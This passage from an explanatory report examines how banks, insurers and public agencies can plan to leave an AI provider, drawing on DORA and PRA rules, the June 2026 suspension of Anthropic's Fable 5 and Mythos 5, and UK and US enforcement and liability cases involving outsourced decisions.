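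Supervisors could measure that by comparing decisions. Suppose a supervisor sends the same 1,000 invented loan files to two lenders, all for applicants who clearly meet both lenders' criteria, and each lender wrongly refuses 100. If the errors are unrelated, both lenders will refuse about ten of the same files, and if the errors are identical, 100. If they both refused the same 60, the supervisor would know that the lenders share a problem, whichever models they use. At the June meeting, members of the industry group also thought that effective testing might need a cross-firm approach. They proposed asking whether the wider system can observe, test and contain the behaviour of AI, as well as whether each firm can use it safely.

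No rule sets a limit on overlap, so the supervisor would have to decide how much is too much and then find a remedy. Requiring lenders to use different models would be expensive and, on the evidence from Kim, Garg and colleagues, might change less than expected. Human review could achieve more. Suppose all lenders share a model that wrongly recommends refusing the same 10% of sound applicants, and each lender's staff, working separately, catch 90% of these errors. The chance that three lenders all refuse a sound applicant is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000. If the staff catch only 10%, the chance is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 1 in 14, compared with 1 in 10 without reviewers.

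This calculation assumes that reviewers at different banks miss different errors. But they may miss the same ones if they all read the same model's recommendation to refuse, and its reasons, before judging the file themselves.

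## Can an institution leave its AI provider?

A lender that suddenly loses its AI model, or finds it has been making the same mistakes as its competitors, needs another way to do the work. Article 28 of DORA, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, requires EU banks and insurers to have an exit strategy for every ICT service that supports a critical or important function. The strategy must cover the supplier's failure, a decline in the quality of its service, and the end of the contract. The firm must be able to leave without disrupting its business, breaching its regulatory duties or giving its customers a worse service.

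The firm must put its exit plan in writing, test it sufficiently and review it periodically. A 2024 regulation supplementing DORA also requires the plan to be realistic and its timetable to fit the contract's termination terms. A plan that takes six months is therefore inadequate if the supplier may stop after three months.

Article 30 of DORA requires contracts for critical or important functions to include a transition period, during which the supplier keeps the service running while the firm moves elsewhere. DORA does not fix the length, but the period must be long enough for the complexity of the service. This works well between a bank and its software vendor, but if the AI provider stops selling to the vendor, the vendor still owes the bank a transition period and may have no model to provide it with.

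British supervisors also plan for a "stressed exit", such as one that follows a supplier's insolvency. In SS2/21, the PRA describes it as a last resort for disruption that other continuity measures cannot manage. Firms should document their plans for it and test them as far as possible. The PRA has no preferred method but wants the firm to keep providing its important services, so a bank with enough clerks could rely on paper. A new version of the statement, *Outsourcing and third party risk management* (2026), takes effect in March 2027. In it, the PRA expects both parties to a material outsourcing contract to take reasonable steps to support tests of the firm's termination plans. If the supplier will not agree to terms the firm needs for compliance, the firm should tell the PRA.

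No financial supervisor asks the city office for an exit plan, yet the office must keep deciding claims if the model becomes unavailable. In the EU, the Data Act gives it some help. Since September 2025, the Act has let customers of cloud services switch supplier with at most two months' notice. The switch should normally take no more than 30 days, or up to seven months if the provider shows that 30 days is technically unfeasible. The Act lets the city take its data away, but it does not help a customer whose provider withdraws the service.

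### What the bank can take with it

When a bank changes its AI model, it has to move several things that it or its vendor built around the old one, and some of them will not work with the new one. Changing email suppliers is simpler because the bank mostly only has to move its messages.

| What the bank uses | Can it move? | What the bank must redo |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | Yes, if the vendor hands them over | Rewrite and test them for the new model |
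| Fine-tuned version | Usually not, but the training examples can | Train the new model on the same examples |
| Searchable index of documents | The documents can, the index usually cannot | Build the index again |
| Test files with known outcomes | Yes | Add cases the new model finds hard |
| Connected agents | Partly | Reconnect them and cancel the old provider's access |
| Staff's knowledge of typical errors | Partly | Learn where the new model goes wrong |

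The main thing an institution cannot take with it is the model's weights, the billions of numbers produced by its training. The provider owns them and normally keeps them on its own or a cloud company's machines. Banks have long used software escrow to protect themselves when vendors fail. A neutral company holds a copy of the program and releases it if the vendor goes out of business. Escrow could give the bank its vendor's loan software, including the standing instructions. But a leading AI developer is very unlikely to put its weights in escrow, and a bank that received them would also need the machines and engineers to run them.

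Instructions written for one model may not work as well on another, even though they are ordinary text. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting of instructions, such as spacing and punctuation. One model's accuracy varied by up to 76 percentage points, and how well a format worked on one model was only weakly related to how well it worked on another. Those models were small by today's standards, and newer ones are probably less sensitive to formatting. Even so, wording that the bank's vendor refined over a year for one model will probably need reworking for the next.

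To let a model search its lending manual, a bank builds an index by converting each passage into a list of numbers that represents the passage's meaning. If the bank switches to another company's software, it must convert every document again, because the new numbers cannot be compared with the old ones. When OpenAI announced in 2023 that it would shut down its older models of this kind, it gave customers about six months and offered to pay for converting their documents again. This conversion usually costs little compared with the work of checking that the new search still finds the right clause.

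The bank also has to be able to answer for decisions it made with the old model. An applicant refused in March may ask in September how much a different income would have changed the result, and by then the bank can no longer rerun the file. It would be safer for the bank to test different incomes when it refuses the loan and save the results with the file.

### Working through an exit plan

An exit plan starts with a trigger, an event after which a named person must act. A slow decline in the service is harder to notice than a complete shutdown. The bank could decide beforehand to start leaving if the error rate on its fixed test files rises above, say, 4%, or if the provider announces that it will retire the model. The first trigger works only if somebody measures the error rate. Of the firms that answered the full Bank of England survey in October, 94% had firm-wide AI policies or standards,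 but only about half reported ongoing monitoring, according to DIGIT.

Next the bank needs a substitute, and the right one depends on the trigger. An older model from the same provider is the quickest to switch to, since the contract and most of the connections stay the same, but it is useless if the provider itself has failed, so the plan should also name a second company. The bank should do the legal work for that company in advance, because it cannot sensibly negotiate audit rights and a transition period in the week its loan software stops.

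The bank then revalidates, which means testing the substitute on its own files before it affects any customer. The new model can make fewer errors overall but more for some applicants. Suppose the bank receives 4,000 files a day, 400 of them from self-employed people, and the old model misread 3% of the files in every group. It made 120 errors a day, 12 of them on files from the self-employed. The new model makes only 80, but 40 of them are on files from the self-employed, whose error rate rises from 3% to 10%. If the bank looks only at the total, it will approve the change.

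In a parallel run, both models temporarily process the same files, but staff use only the old model's output. If the models process 4,000 files a day and disagree on 5% of them, staff have 200 disagreements to examine each day. At 12 minutes each, that takes 40 hours, or a full working day for five people. A parallel run is impossible if the provider suddenly withdraws the old model. If the bank kept last month's files and the old model's results, it can still run those files through the substitute and compare the results.

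Until the substitute is ready, people have to do the work. Suppose a large bank uses a model to summarise those 4,000 credit files a day. A person takes 12 minutes to summarise one, so a day's files would take 100 people working eight hours each. The bank has 20 people who still know how to do this. They finish 800 files a day and leave 3,200, so after ten working days without the model, 32,000 files are waiting.

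The backlog after *d* days is *d* × (4,000 − 40 × *s*), where *s* is the number of trained staff and each can summarise 40 files a day.

| Trained staff | Files waiting after 3 days | Files waiting after 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9,600 | 32,000 |
| 50 | 6,000 | 20,000 |
| 76 | 2,880 | 9,600 |

A bank with 20 trained people and a substitute that is ready in three days has the same backlog as a bank with 76 trained people and a substitute that is ready in ten days. In this example, preparing the substitute in advance reduces the backlog as much as training 56 more people, and presumably costs far less.

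The backlog remains when a model is available again. The model could summarise 32,000 files in a day or two, but the loan officers who decide on them would face eight normal days' worth of extra applications. If the 20 people worked through the backlog by hand instead, they would need 40 working days. An American lender generally has to tell an applicant the outcome within 30 days of receiving a complete application, so it would then miss the deadline for many of them. The bank should decide beforehand which files go first, for example by putting a family about to lose a house purchase ahead of someone refinancing a car.

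### Twelve working days in June

At 5:21 pm in Washington (11:21 pm in Frankfurt) on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an export control directive from the US government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive required it to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most advanced models, by foreign nationals anywhere, including its own foreign employees. The company disabled both models for every customer that evening.

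The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that it involved a way of getting round Fable's safeguards, which the company considered minor, and called the matter a misunderstanding. Its customers therefore could not judge how long the shutdown would last. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the government withdrew the directive on 30 June. Customers regained access on 1 July, after 12 working days without it. The large bank in the example would have had 38,400 files waiting if it had relied on one of the two models and had no substitute.

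Few banks can have finished validating Fable or Mythos for lending before Anthropic took them offline. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reports that Anthropic had released Fable widely only that week and kept Mythos tightly restricted. All of Anthropic's other models kept working, including Claude Opus 4.8, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig noted, so most customers had a substitute from the same company under the same contract.

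When access to Fable 5 was suspended, new sessions in Claude's own applications ran on another model, according to *Suspending Fable 5 access*, an unofficial guide. Software that called Fable directly received an error message until its developers changed it to call a different model. This took a few minutes if the developer had made the model's name a setting. The error is inconvenient, but it is safer for a bank. If the provider had automatically switched the bank's loan software to another model, the bank would have gone on refusing people loans on the advice of a model it had never tested.

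Some organisations regained access earlier. On 26 June the government again allowed more than 100 approved companies and federal agencies to use Mythos 5, according to Captain Compliance's *Trump Administration Partially Lifts Anthropic AI Export Ban*. A foreign institution could not count on being among them. The business magazine Raconteur reports that the government's AI adviser described British banks' restricted access to Mythos as a wake-up call.

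The directive also exposed a limit of the transition periods that DORA requires. A supplier can hardly keep a promise to continue service for six months if its own government orders it to stop immediately. Banks also cannot plan around the government's criteria, because nobody outside government knows them well. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, called the June letter "standardless". In October, Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration had still not published its framework for advanced models, so it was unclear which models the framework covered.

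A European bank that moves from one American provider to another protects itself against one company's failure, but both companies are subject to the US government. A technology industry source said in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that customers abroad would find it harder to commit to American AI.

### When the customer is told to leave

American public bodies had already faced the opposite problem, having to stop using a provider that was willing to continue. In late February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to drop its restrictions on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Agencies had to stop immediately, except for the Department of War and some others, which had six months to phase the models out. The department also designated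 Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might endanger military systems.

Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the order and the designation. In April, however, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation under a different statute. Rozenshtein wrote in June that the company was still fighting the Pentagon's blacklisting in court. The legal site Just Security mentions speculation that the dispute helps explain why the June export directive singled out Anthropic.

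An agency's exit plan has to allow for such reversals. An official who finished moving a system to another provider in March could have learned a few days later that the order was on hold, while one who waited might have had to start again in April. Six months is a reasonable time to replace a model that drafts letters, but it is short for one that agents use to reach several internal systems, because the agency has to reconnect each system and then test them all together. Agencies told to stop at once had no time to revalidate a replacement or run it alongside the old model, so they needed a substitute they had already tested.

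### Routine retirement

Most withdrawals are routine. AI providers retire old models to free computing capacity for newer ones, and a model that was the best on sale may be gone within two years. Anthropic has promised in its published policy to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. Cloud companies that resell models publish their own retirement dates. Fine-tuned versions usually become unavailable when the model they are based on is retired.

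Sixty days is about 42 working days. If the vendor takes 15 to adapt its instructions, and the bank then needs ten to test the new version, ten for a parallel run and five for approval, they finish with two working days to spare. If the vendor forwards the notice a week late, they miss the deadline by three. The bank should therefore ask the vendor to pass on retirement notices at once and, better still, to plan each replacement when the successor model appears instead of waiting for the old model's end date to be announced.

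Retiring a model may also fall outside the contract's exit clauses. Because the provider has not ended the contract and still offers a service with a different model, the mandatory transition period may never begin. A bank that wants to keep one version for a year has to negotiate that separately, and a small bank will often have to accept the cloud company's standard terms.

### Plans that nobody has tried

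British firms had a tested exit plan for 35% of the cloud relationships they considered both critical and hard to replace, according to the Bank of England survey of October 2026. For the rest, they had either no plan or an untested one. Banks have had years to prepare for leaving cloud providers. They are probably no better prepared to leave a foundation model, which most have used for less time and understand less well.

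Companies further down the subcontracting chain need exit plans too. CFOtech UK's *Financial firms risk disruption by neglecting supplier exit plans* (2025) reports that almost 80% of financial firms in a survey by the Centre for Financial Professionals and Escode had not checked whether their technology vendors were ready for the failure of the vendors' own essential suppliers. Escode sells services for such failures and benefits from alarming figures, but this one is plausible. A bank can ask its vendor which model the software would run on next Monday if the present one stopped tonight, and when the vendor last tested that switch.

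A bank could test its exit plan by taking the model away from one lending team for a morning without warning and seeing how many files the team completes and whether anyone can find the manual procedure. A plan that looks sound on paper can fail because the only person who knew the old procedure has retired.

### A second provider, open weights or trained people

Raconteur argues that replacing an AI provider becomes far harder than swapping traditional software once a bank has built the model into its main processes. There are few hard figures on this. In mid-2025 Menlo Ventures, an investment firm that owns part of Anthropic, surveyed companies that build on language models. It found that 11% had switched providers in the past year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same provider. Low switching could mean that leaving is expensive, or only that customers were content, but either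 way a bank that has only upgraded with one provider has no experience of moving to another.

The cheapest way to practise leaving a provider is to keep a second one in regular use. The large bank could send 200 of its 4,000 files a day through the second model as well as the first. If the two disagreed on 5% of those, staff would have ten files to examine each day, which would take two hours. The bank would then have a signed contract, working connections, instructions adapted to the second model, and about 4,000 compared files a month. A bank that buys loan software would have to ask its vendor to arrange this, and could expect to pay more.

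Capable models tend to make similar mistakes, which makes a second model a poor check on the first but a better replacement for it. Capacity is a bigger worry if many banks switch to the same substitute at once. Some contracts reserve capacity for a fee, which the bank pays even if it never needs the capacity. More suppliers would also help. The trade association techUK published a paper in November on competition and supplier choice in AI and cloud markets for financial services, according to Business Quarter's *Financial firms face growing AI dependencies* (2026).

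A bank that downloads an open-weight model and runs it itself faces almost no risk that the developer will withdraw it. As Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, developers lose control once the weights are public. This makes it harder for a government to restrict a dangerous model, but it also lets a bank run the same version in three years' time. The bank then has to handle hosting and security and pay to keep suitable machines ready. If it rents those machines from a cloud company, it depends on that company instead, though cloud companies are easier to replace than a particular model. A government could also forbid the bank to use the model.

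The bank with 300 employees probably can't realistically host its own model, except for narrow tasks, such as reading payslips, that a small model can do on one machine. The city office is in a similar position but could share the cost. For example, 20 cities could pay one public IT company to maintain a common substitute.

An institution also needs people who can do the work without AI, and their skill can fade. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one growth 28.4% of the time before AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time, and reading a credit file is a different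 skill. Still, the doctors had years of experience, and the decline appeared within months.

The large bank could keep its 20 people in practice by having each of them summarise five files a day without the model. That takes each person an hour a day, or 20 hours in total, the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. The same files can also serve as the random sample that staff judge before they see the model's output.

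## Who has been held responsible when outsourced decisions went wrong?

On Christmas Eve 2015, a fault at the company that authorised card payments for R. Raphael & Sons, a small British bank, stopped three card programmes for more than eight hours. The bank had no fallback. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2019), 3,367 customers could not use their cards, and 5,356 transactions worth £558,400 failed.

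Raphaels had only a limited agreement with that company. Raphaels had hired programme managers, who in turn hired the card processors, much as the loan software vendor in the running example buys from an AI provider. It relied on the programme managers to notice problems further down the chain, and its own continuity plans covered only the services it performed itself. It had also failed to investigate properly when the same processor broke down in April 2014. In its statement of the risks it would accept, the board mentioned one specific outsourcing risk, that a single programme manager might bring in too much of a division's profit.

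In May 2019 the PRA and the FCA fined Raphaels about £1.9 million, more than three times the value of the failed transactions (*FCA and PRA jointly fine Raphaels Bank £1.89m for outsourcing failings*, 2019). The PRA had already fined Raphaels over outsourcing in 2015, and it treated the repetition as particularly serious.

### Software that suspected fraud

Liberty Mutual Insurance Europe's case is closer to an AI case because software helped to refuse claims. From 2010 an outside administrator ran Liberty's mobile phone insurance, including all claims and complaints. Between 2012 and 2015 it used voice analytics software to detect fraud. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2018) describes 3,171 claims that the administrator refused on suspicion of fraud. The administrator had too little evidence for some of these refusals, and it did not investigate some claims properly because it relied too much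 on the software. It also unfairly refused claims from about 6,000 customers who had not installed a particular app.

Liberty remained responsible even though it had passed on nearly everything else. It kept a small percentage of the premiums and reinsured all the losses with companies connected to the administrator. Those companies therefore saved money on every refused claim, which is the kind of incentive Delaware's ban on savings-based fees is meant to remove.

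Liberty had warnings. Its audit committee saw that phone insurance customers complained more than its business clients, but concluded that this was normal for retail insurance. It asked for more detail in 2011 and did not get it that year. Most of the 1,627 customers who complained about being refused for reporting a loss late or not installing the app got the decision reversed, but customers who never complained had no such chance of a reversal. The FCA fined Liberty £5,280,800, and the administrator ran a scheme that offered customers nearly £4 million in redress.

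In April 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform built by its sister company SABIS, which would also operate it. The data arrived safely, but the platform did not work properly, and the problems affected all 550 branches. The Bank of England reports that TSB took until December to return to normal and paid customers £32.7 million in redress. In December 2022 the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined the bank a total of £48.65 million. The PRA blamed TSB's undue reliance on SABIS as a member of the same group.

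All three firms were allowed to outsource the work, and the regulators punished them for failing to oversee it. Retained responsibility, as British supervisors enforce it, is therefore more a duty to supervise properly than a guarantee that nothing will go wrong. A bank that tested its supplier thoroughly would have a reasonable defence against a fine if something went wrong anyway, though it might owe its customers compensation.

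### The manager who relied on a letter

A fine on a bank falls mainly on its shareholders. Since 2016 the UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime has also attached duties to named people in banks, and it later extended to insurers and most other financial firms. A regulator approves each senior manager before they start, and a written statement sets out what they are responsible for. Firms must assign each of the regime's "prescribed responsibilities", which include compliance with the outsourcing rules, to a senior manager. Senior managers may delegate the work, but if something goes wrong in their area, the regulator asks whether they took reasonable steps to prevent it.

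Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, was responsible for the relationship with SABIS. He knew the supplier well because he had run its Spanish arm before joining the bank. On 5 April 2018, 17 days before TSB moved to its new platform, SABIS sent a letter expressing confidence that the platform was ready. Some tests were unfinished, and the letter relied on assurances from SABIS's own suppliers, which came with caveats. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) describes these assurances as partly statements of good intention or expectation. Abarca did not check whether SABIS had examined them critically. His attestation covered SABIS's readiness in one paragraph, which called the letter reliable, and the board never received the letter.

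The PRA fined him £81,620. It rejected the idea that he could rely on SABIS's suppliers having contracts that met the outsourcing rules.

AI vendors write similar letters. If a vendor tells a bank that a new model "performed as well or better in our internal tests", the manager needs to ask which tests it ran, on what documents, and which ones the model failed. Most firms in the Bank of England's October survey relied on such assurances, so many managers are in a position like Abarca's. A manager who had the bank test the model on its own payslips before signing would be in a much stronger position.

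### Who holds the duty for a bought-in model?

No prescribed responsibility covers AI, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out, so each firm has to decide which manager answers for it. That could plausibly be the manager responsible for outsourcing, the one responsible for technology, or the head of lending, who uses the model's output. In its model risk statement, SS1/23, the PRA also expects the banks covered to put a senior manager in charge of model risk.

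Suppose a new version of the foundation model starts to misread self-employed applicants' accounts. The outsourcing manager has checked that the contract contains the required clauses, and the technology manager has checked that the service is always available. The head of lending sees more refusals and attributes them to the economy. All three could argue that they took reasonable steps in their own areas, even though nobody tested the model. A bank can avoid this by recording responsibility for the model, including its updates, in one person's statement.

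In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the FCA to explain by the end of the year what assurance it expects from senior managers when AI causes harm, according to Regulation Tomorrow. On 19 October the FCA published examples of good and poor practice in areas including governance and accountability. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), expects closer supervision to follow. The lawyer David Rundle thought the findings did little to clarify what the regulator expects, according to Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026). The FCA's November statement on AI agents confirmed that senior managers remain responsible but did not specify which one.

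Most of what lawyers have written about enforcement over AI is still prediction. Regulation Tomorrow (2025) discussed what FCA actions might look like and recommended thorough checks on outside providers. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that lawyers expect action over failings the FCA has detected at more than 200 companies. In the United States, the student lender Earnest agreed in July 2025 to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million over its AI underwriting, but the state objected to how Earnest had developed and tested its models, not to a supplier's conduct. It is therefore hard to predict how a regulator would treat a bank whose AI supplier changed a model without warning, though the reasoning in the TSB and Raphaels cases would easily apply.

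### Michigan's fraud system

A public body that relies on a contractor's system can do more damage than an insurer, because it can take people's money without going to court first. In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a computer system that cost about $47 million. FAST Enterprises built the main software, SAS Institute supplied fraud detection tools and CSG Government Solutions helped manage the project.

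MiDAS compared claimants' information with employers' records. If the two differed, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account that people stopped checking once they had found work. Someone who did not answer in time could be found guilty of fraud without any official looking at the case. The system also spread earnings evenly across a quarter. A person who earned $7,800 in six weeks and then lost their job would appear to have earned $600 in each of the quarter's 13 weeks, including the seven without work. Australia's Robodebt scheme made a similar mistake with annual income. The penalty under MiDAS was four times the overpayment, on top of repayment, so a person accused of wrongly receiving $3,000 could owe $15,000 before interest. The state collected such debts by seizing tax refunds and wages.

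An early review of 22,427 automated findings of fraud concluded that 93% were wrong. The agency later published fuller figures.

| How the agency found fraud | Cases reviewed | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

The two groups of cases together produced about 44,000 wrong findings. Human involvement roughly halved the error rate, if the two groups were comparable, but 44 of every 100 people labelled as frauds were still wrongly accused, which is indefensible.

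Several claimants sued state officials and the contractors in *Cahoo v SAS*. US federal law lets people sue anyone who violates their constitutional rights while exercising state power, and private companies usually argue that they exercise none. In 2018 a federal judge in Michigan let claims against the contractors proceed because the claimants alleged that the contractors had worked jointly with the state to create and run a system that decided cases without a fair hearing. A judge at this early stage assumes that the claimants' account is true, so the ruling did not establish that the contractors had done anything wrong. In January 2019 a federal appeals court refused to give the state officials immunity from the same type of claim.

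The best-known settlement came from a separate case, *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency*. Michigan's highest court ruled in July 2022 that claimants could seek damages from the state for violations of its constitution, and the state then agreed to pay $20 million. Taxpayers therefore funded both MiDAS and the compensation. Michigan law now requires an employee or agent of the agency to examine the facts before the agency finds that someone committed fraud. The word "agent" seems to allow a contractor's staff to do this.

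### A duty that survives a careful choice of contractor

In July 2000 a ten-year-old girl, Annie Woodland, suffered a severe brain injury during a school swimming lesson in Essex. An independent contractor had supplied the teacher and the lifeguard. The council that ran the school argued that its only duty was to choose a suitable contractor, and that it was not liable for mistakes by people it did not employ.

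In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), the UK Supreme Court held that the council could be liable, because it owed her a "non-delegable duty of care". This is a duty to make sure that somebody takes care, whoever does the work. The court limited it to cases with five features:

1. The victim is a child, a patient or someone similarly dependent on the defendant's protection.
2. They were already in the defendant's custody or care, so that the defendant had taken on a positive duty to protect them.
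3. They have no control over how the defendant performs that duty.
4. The defendant has handed part of the duty itself to a third party, along with the control that goes with it.
5. The third party was negligent in performing that part.

In 2015 the High Court found that the teacher and the lifeguard had been negligent, and the council was liable.

The name "non-delegable" is misleading, because the council was allowed to hire the contractor. The rule makes the institution liable even if it supervised the contractor well, unlike retained responsibility as British financial regulators enforce it.

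| Rule | May an outsider do the work? | Whose fault matters? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on delegation, as in the dockers' cases | No | Nobody's, since the decision is invalid anyway |
| Retained responsibility, as in the TSB case | Yes | The institution's, for poor oversight |
| Non-delegable duty of care | Yes | The contractor's, for carelessness |

Suppose a care home pays a company to watch its residents at night, and the company uses an AI model to detect falls. If the company carelessly sets the alarm threshold too high and a resident lies injured until morning, the home would probably be liable, even if it chose the company carefully. If the model missed a fall and nobody was careless, the fifth condition would not be met, because only people and companies can be negligent. A refused loan applicant could hardly use the rule, because they are not in the bank's care and usually suffer only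 financial loss.

### What can a firm recover from its AI provider?

An institution that has compensated its customers can try to recover the money from its supplier. TSB recorded £330.2 million of costs from the failed move in 2018 and a provisional recovery of £153.0 million from SABIS (TSB, 2019). The following year it recorded another £35.6 million of costs and recovered £39.6 million (TSB, 2020), which brought the total recovered to £192.6 million, or 53% of the costs. But SABIS and TSB had the same owner, the Spanish bank Sabadell, so the group was largely moving a loss from one subsidiary to another.

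An AI provider would accept far less liability. The standard commercial terms of OpenAI and Anthropic have limited each company's total liability to roughly what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. They also exclude lost profits and other indirect losses, and do not guarantee accurate output. Both companies offer to defend business customers against certain copyright claims, but this is little help to a bank that has wrongly rejected applicants. Large customers can sometimes negotiate a higher cap, usually for data breaches.

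Suppose 40 banks use the same loan software, and a faulty model update makes each of them wrongly refuse 5,000 applicants. Each bank pays those applicants €400 each and spends €250,000 on rechecking files, for a total of €2.25 million per bank and €90 million across all 40. Each bank pays the vendor €300,000 a year, and the vendor pays the AI provider €2.4 million a year to cover all 40 banks. If every contract caps liability at one year's fees and each party recovers the maximum from the next, the loss is divided as follows.

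| Who bears the loss | Amount |
|---|---|
| The 40 banks | €78.0 million |
| The software vendor | €9.6 million |
| The AI provider | €2.4 million |

The provider whose update caused the errors bears less than 3% of the loss. It could bear even less if the losses do not count as direct, or if it cannot pay its share without going bankrupt. Its yearly income from these banks is €12 million. A bank in England could ask a court to strike down an unreasonable liability cap in a provider's standard terms, but may not be able to if the provider is abroad or the contract is under foreign law.

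Banks have even less chance of passing on a regulator's fine. English courts are reluctant to let a company recover a penalty for its own wrongdoing from someone else, and FCA rules forbid firms from insuring against FCA fines.

### Should the provider answer as well?

Holding only the institution responsible gives it a strong reason to check its suppliers, but gives the AI provider only a weak reason to prevent lending errors. Economists who study accident law generally want liability to fall on whoever can avoid the harm at the lowest cost. If a model misreads payslips after an update, that may well be the provider, which can test the new version once, while 40 banks would each have to test it separately. The provider also has reason to be careful because customers who lose money will leave if they can. But as the previous section showed, leaving is slow, and most customers will never learn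 which update caused a particular error.

The argument against sharing responsibility is that each party would blame the others. A refused applicant would have to find out whether the fault lay in the model's training, the vendor's instructions or the bank's cut-off, and would need documents from three companies to prove it. Under the present rule, they can complain to the bank that refused them. The provider can also fairly object that it sells a general tool, has never seen the loan criteria and would have to raise its prices for everyone if it accepted liability for every use.

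This objection is a convincing argument against dividing responsibility, but a much weaker one against adding a second responsible party. The law can let the applicant recover everything from the bank and leave the bank to pursue its suppliers. A federal judge in California took a step in this direction in July 2024, in a case outside finance. In *Mobley v Workday*, a job applicant sued Workday, whose software screens candidates for employers. The judge let the case go ahead on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated rejecting candidates to it. Treating Workday as an agent does not release the employers from responsibility.

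European legislators have done less for people who lose money. From 9 December 2026, new EU product liability rules will treat software as a product, so an injured person can claim from its manufacturer without proving negligence. The rules cover injury, damaged property and lost data, but not losses from a wrongly refused loan. The European Commission also proposed a directive that would have made it easier to prove fault in claims about AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

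Institutions could negotiate better contracts without waiting for new laws. Providers and vendors are unlikely to accept unlimited liability for every wrong answer, since some errors are inevitable and the customer decides how to use the output. They have less excuse for refusing a higher liability cap on failures that they alone control and that are easy to prove, such as replacing a model without the promised notice. A bank that has logged the model's version and kept its test results could show what changed and when, and could claim the cost of rechecking every file since the change.
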